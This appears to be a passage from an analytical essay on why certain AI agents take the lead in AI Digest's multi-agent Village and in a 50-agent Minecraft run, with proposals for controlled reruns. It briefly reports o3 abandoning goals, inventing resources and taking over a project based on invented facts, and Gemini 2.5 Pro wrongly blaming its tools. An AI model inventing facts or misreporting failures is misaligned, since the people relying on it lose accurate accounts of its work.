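The statistics also cast some doubt on the description of Gemini as easily discouraged. Over the whole period, Gemini 2.5 Pro used barely more negative language than o3, and less than Opus 4.1. Its negative language peaked around 15 July 2025, at the end of the merchandise contest, when it was publishing a plea for help. Its discouragement seems to have come more from one very bad fortnight than from a gloomy temperament.

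If a tendency to lead exists, it probably belongs to a particular model and not to everything its developer makes. On the same 2025 chart, three OpenAI models have different scores: o3 is at +0.4, GPT-5 at 0.0 and GPT-4.1 at −0.1. Later models didn't reliably show the same habits either. By early 2026, Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2 abandon goals or invent resources as o3 did, and Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without expressing distress.

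### The same agent in different company

Some agents appear on several of AI Digest's charts, with different colleagues on each. The table shows their net requests per hour. The #best column comes from the Gemini 3.1 Pro chart, which appears to cover that room.

| Agent | #rest, 16 agents | #best, 12 agents | Later chart, 38 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +1.0 | – | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.3 | – | −0.2 |
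| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.2 | – | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 | – | +0.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Haiku went from being the most directed agent in its room to giving slightly more directions than it received, and Opus 4.5 changed in the opposite direction. Opus 4.7, the most useful case, directed others in #best, where it was training the leader, but not in #rest. The model and its memory file were the same in both rooms, so neither can explain the change by itself. The room, the goal or both must have mattered.

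Part of the variation is arithmetic, because the Fine-Tuned Leader's many requests lowered its colleagues' rates in #best. This probably accounts for much of Kimi's −0.5.

A few agents are more consistent. DeepSeek is above zero on both of its charts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is below zero on both, as it was in 2025. This is some evidence for a lasting tendency, but it doesn't show that the tendency comes from the model. Gemini may have behaved the same way in 2025 and 2026 because of how Google trained it or because it has been reading its own notes for a year and a half.

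Opus 4.5 was the only model with two copies in the Village for any length of time. The second, Opus 4.5 (Claude Code), joined in January 2026 with different software and its own memory. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* describes it suggesting concrete tasks on arrival and soon handling most of the changes that other agents proposed to shared code. AI Digest shows it at −0.2 on the #rest chart and the original at +0.3. About two-thirds of the pairs of agents on that chart are closer together than these two copies.

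AI Digest's profile attributes the difference to the software. That may be right, but the second copy also joined two months later and didn't stay as long, so the two figures cover different goals. Binksmith, who was testing whether the Village's software held the models back, noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies over four months, even though they ended up in different roles.

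An agent can also look like a leader because of the tools it lacks. If AI Digest's charts count requests like "please click this for me" as directing, some of DeepSeek's +1.0 reflects how often it needed help with a screen it can't see.

Joining dates also matter. Opus 4 arrived on 23 May 2025, a week into the event goal and five weeks after o3. By then the other agents were used to working with o3. Opus 4 may have had no tendency to lead, or the role may already have been filled. Nobody can tell which from a single run in which o3 joined first.

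### Gemini's list of bugs

Early accidents can determine how an agent behaves much later, which researchers call *path dependence*. Tekofsky's main example is Gemini 2.5 Pro in the merchandise contest. Each misclick it recorded as a bug made the next one look like a bug too, and it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product.

A simple model, known in mathematics as Pólya's urn, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an agent starts with two notes, one blaming the software for a failure and one blaming itself. Each time something fails, it picks one of its notes at random and writes a new one with the same explanation. After hundreds of failures, the share of notes that blame the software settles near a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Two identical agents following this rule could finish with opposite beliefs because of which notes they happened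 to pick in their first few sessions.

Real agents also have evidence to go on, and others can correct them. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the other agents talked Gemini out of its belief in a hostile adversary. In one afternoon, Gemini ran some network tests, retracted the theory and published a blog post. The retraction didn't last long, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. In November, Gemini reported that the search function on the agents' census was "completely broken", then conceded that its own testing was at fault.

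Both explanations fit this history. Gemini 2.5 Pro may tend to blame its tools, in which case a fresh copy would soon do the same. Or this copy may have had bad luck in July 2025 and been reading about it in its notes ever since. Some of its browser trouble was real, which would have made the notes more convincing. Tekofsky asks whether a new copy would develop the same pattern, but the Village has never run one.

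The same process could produce a coordinator. An agent that happens to assign the first tasks may record in its notes that it is in charge, and its colleagues may record this too, so they all start the next day with the same leader in their notes. o3's title of "ops lead" could have begun this way, although o3 was also unusually quick to claim it.

### Fifty copies of one model

An experiment outside the Village removed differences between models by using only one. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a run, built with the company Olam Labs, in which 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in the computer game Minecraft with the goal to "Build a thriving civilization." They had a directory of agents and a shared computer for files, and they sent about 5,900 private messages.

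The agents formed a hierarchy that followed the order of the directory, with Ada, who was listed first, as the leader. Other agents asked her for approval, and she wrote the colony's plan, which recorded who was building the shelter and who was in charge of food. Another agent, Ines, ran the rationing system and approved individual pieces of fish.

All 50 agents were the same model, so differences between models can't explain why Ada led and Ines did not. The most likely reason is that agents looking for someone to ask started at the top of the list. Ada then had more messages than anyone else and knew the most about what was going on, which gave the others a good reason to keep asking her.

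The position didn't make Ada a good leader. Twenty-two of the run's 34 deaths came on the first night, and an agent that died lost only the equipment it was carrying. Still, after the third night, Ada told the hungry colony to stop optional building and distant scouting and to wait in closed shelters for short tasks. The agents, who had started out exploring, ended up mostly hiding and rationing food.

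This was also a single run, and Y Combinator doesn't report trying the directory in a different order. The model could still matter, because GPT-6.1 Sol may be especially inclined to look for someone in charge, while 50 copies of o3 might all have made themselves operations lead. In the Village, where GPT-6.1 Sol works among agents that already know each other, it directs others at a modest +0.1 an hour. The experiment shows that an arbitrary position can be enough to determine which agent leads, at least among identical agents with no shared past.

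### One agent or the whole Village

Tekofsky reports that when the staff gave a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, it was typically about as effective as the whole group. The group had several times as many computers and working hours, so either the extra agents added little, or the time they spent agreeing, waiting and dealing with each other's mistakes cancelled out what they added.

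If so, a coordinator had less to offer than it seems, because even a very good one could only recover the time the agents lost by working as a group. Tekofsky doesn't say which goals the staff repeated, which models they used or how they judged the results, so "about as effective" deserves little weight. The rerun of the games contest also suggests that working as a group has advantages, since the agents found better games when they could see what others were playing. The chat may help agents discover things but still be a poor way to divide up work.

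Solo runs could help separate o3's character from the influence of other agents. Working alone, o3 would have nobody to direct, but if it still abandoned its goal to work on a spreadsheet, its colleagues couldn't be the cause.

The staff chose to run one continuous history mainly because they want the public to see what current AI can do, and one story is much easier to follow than dozens of repeats. Binksmith also wants to see what culture emerges over a long time, which repeated fresh starts would prevent. The drawback is that the Village offers what Tekofsky calls "existence proofs". It can show that an agent took over a project based on invented facts, but not how often that model would do so.

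### Runs that would separate the explanations

The simplest test would be to repeat one joint goal, such as the search for a venue, with the same four models and empty memory files. If all four were equally likely to take charge, o3 would have a 25% chance of leading any given run and a less than 2% chance of leading at least four out of five. Five short runs could therefore reveal a strong tendency, but detecting a weak one would take many more.

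These runs would also need to vary the order in which the agents join, appear in the prompt and get their first turn. Otherwise o3 might win every time for the reason Ada did. If the agent in first position took the lead whichever model it ran on, the role would depend mostly on the circumstances.

Memory needs a separate test, in which the staff could start some runs with the agents' real memory files and others with blank ones. It would be more revealing to give a Claude model the file in which o3 describes itself as running operations, with the names changed. If Claude started assigning tasks, the notes would be enough to create the role, but if it went back to its own work, such as making a sign-up form, the model would matter more.

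The last test would replace the model behind one agent but keep the agent's name, accounts and notes, so the other agents would expect the same things of it. If the staff also ran the old model again for comparison, any change in how much the agent directed the others would come from the new model.

The cost is an obstacle but not prohibitive. Binksmith put the cost of the whole Village at around $10,000 a month in June 2026, when it had more than 15 agents working four hours a day. Runs with four agents should be much cheaper. A bigger problem may be that developers withdraw older models. Nobody can rerun the San Francisco event with o3 once OpenAI stops offering it.

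Researchers could do some of the work without new runs. They could look for days when the usual coordinator was stuck or offline and check whether another agent took over, and whether it gave the role back when the first one returned. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people who analyse the Village's data.
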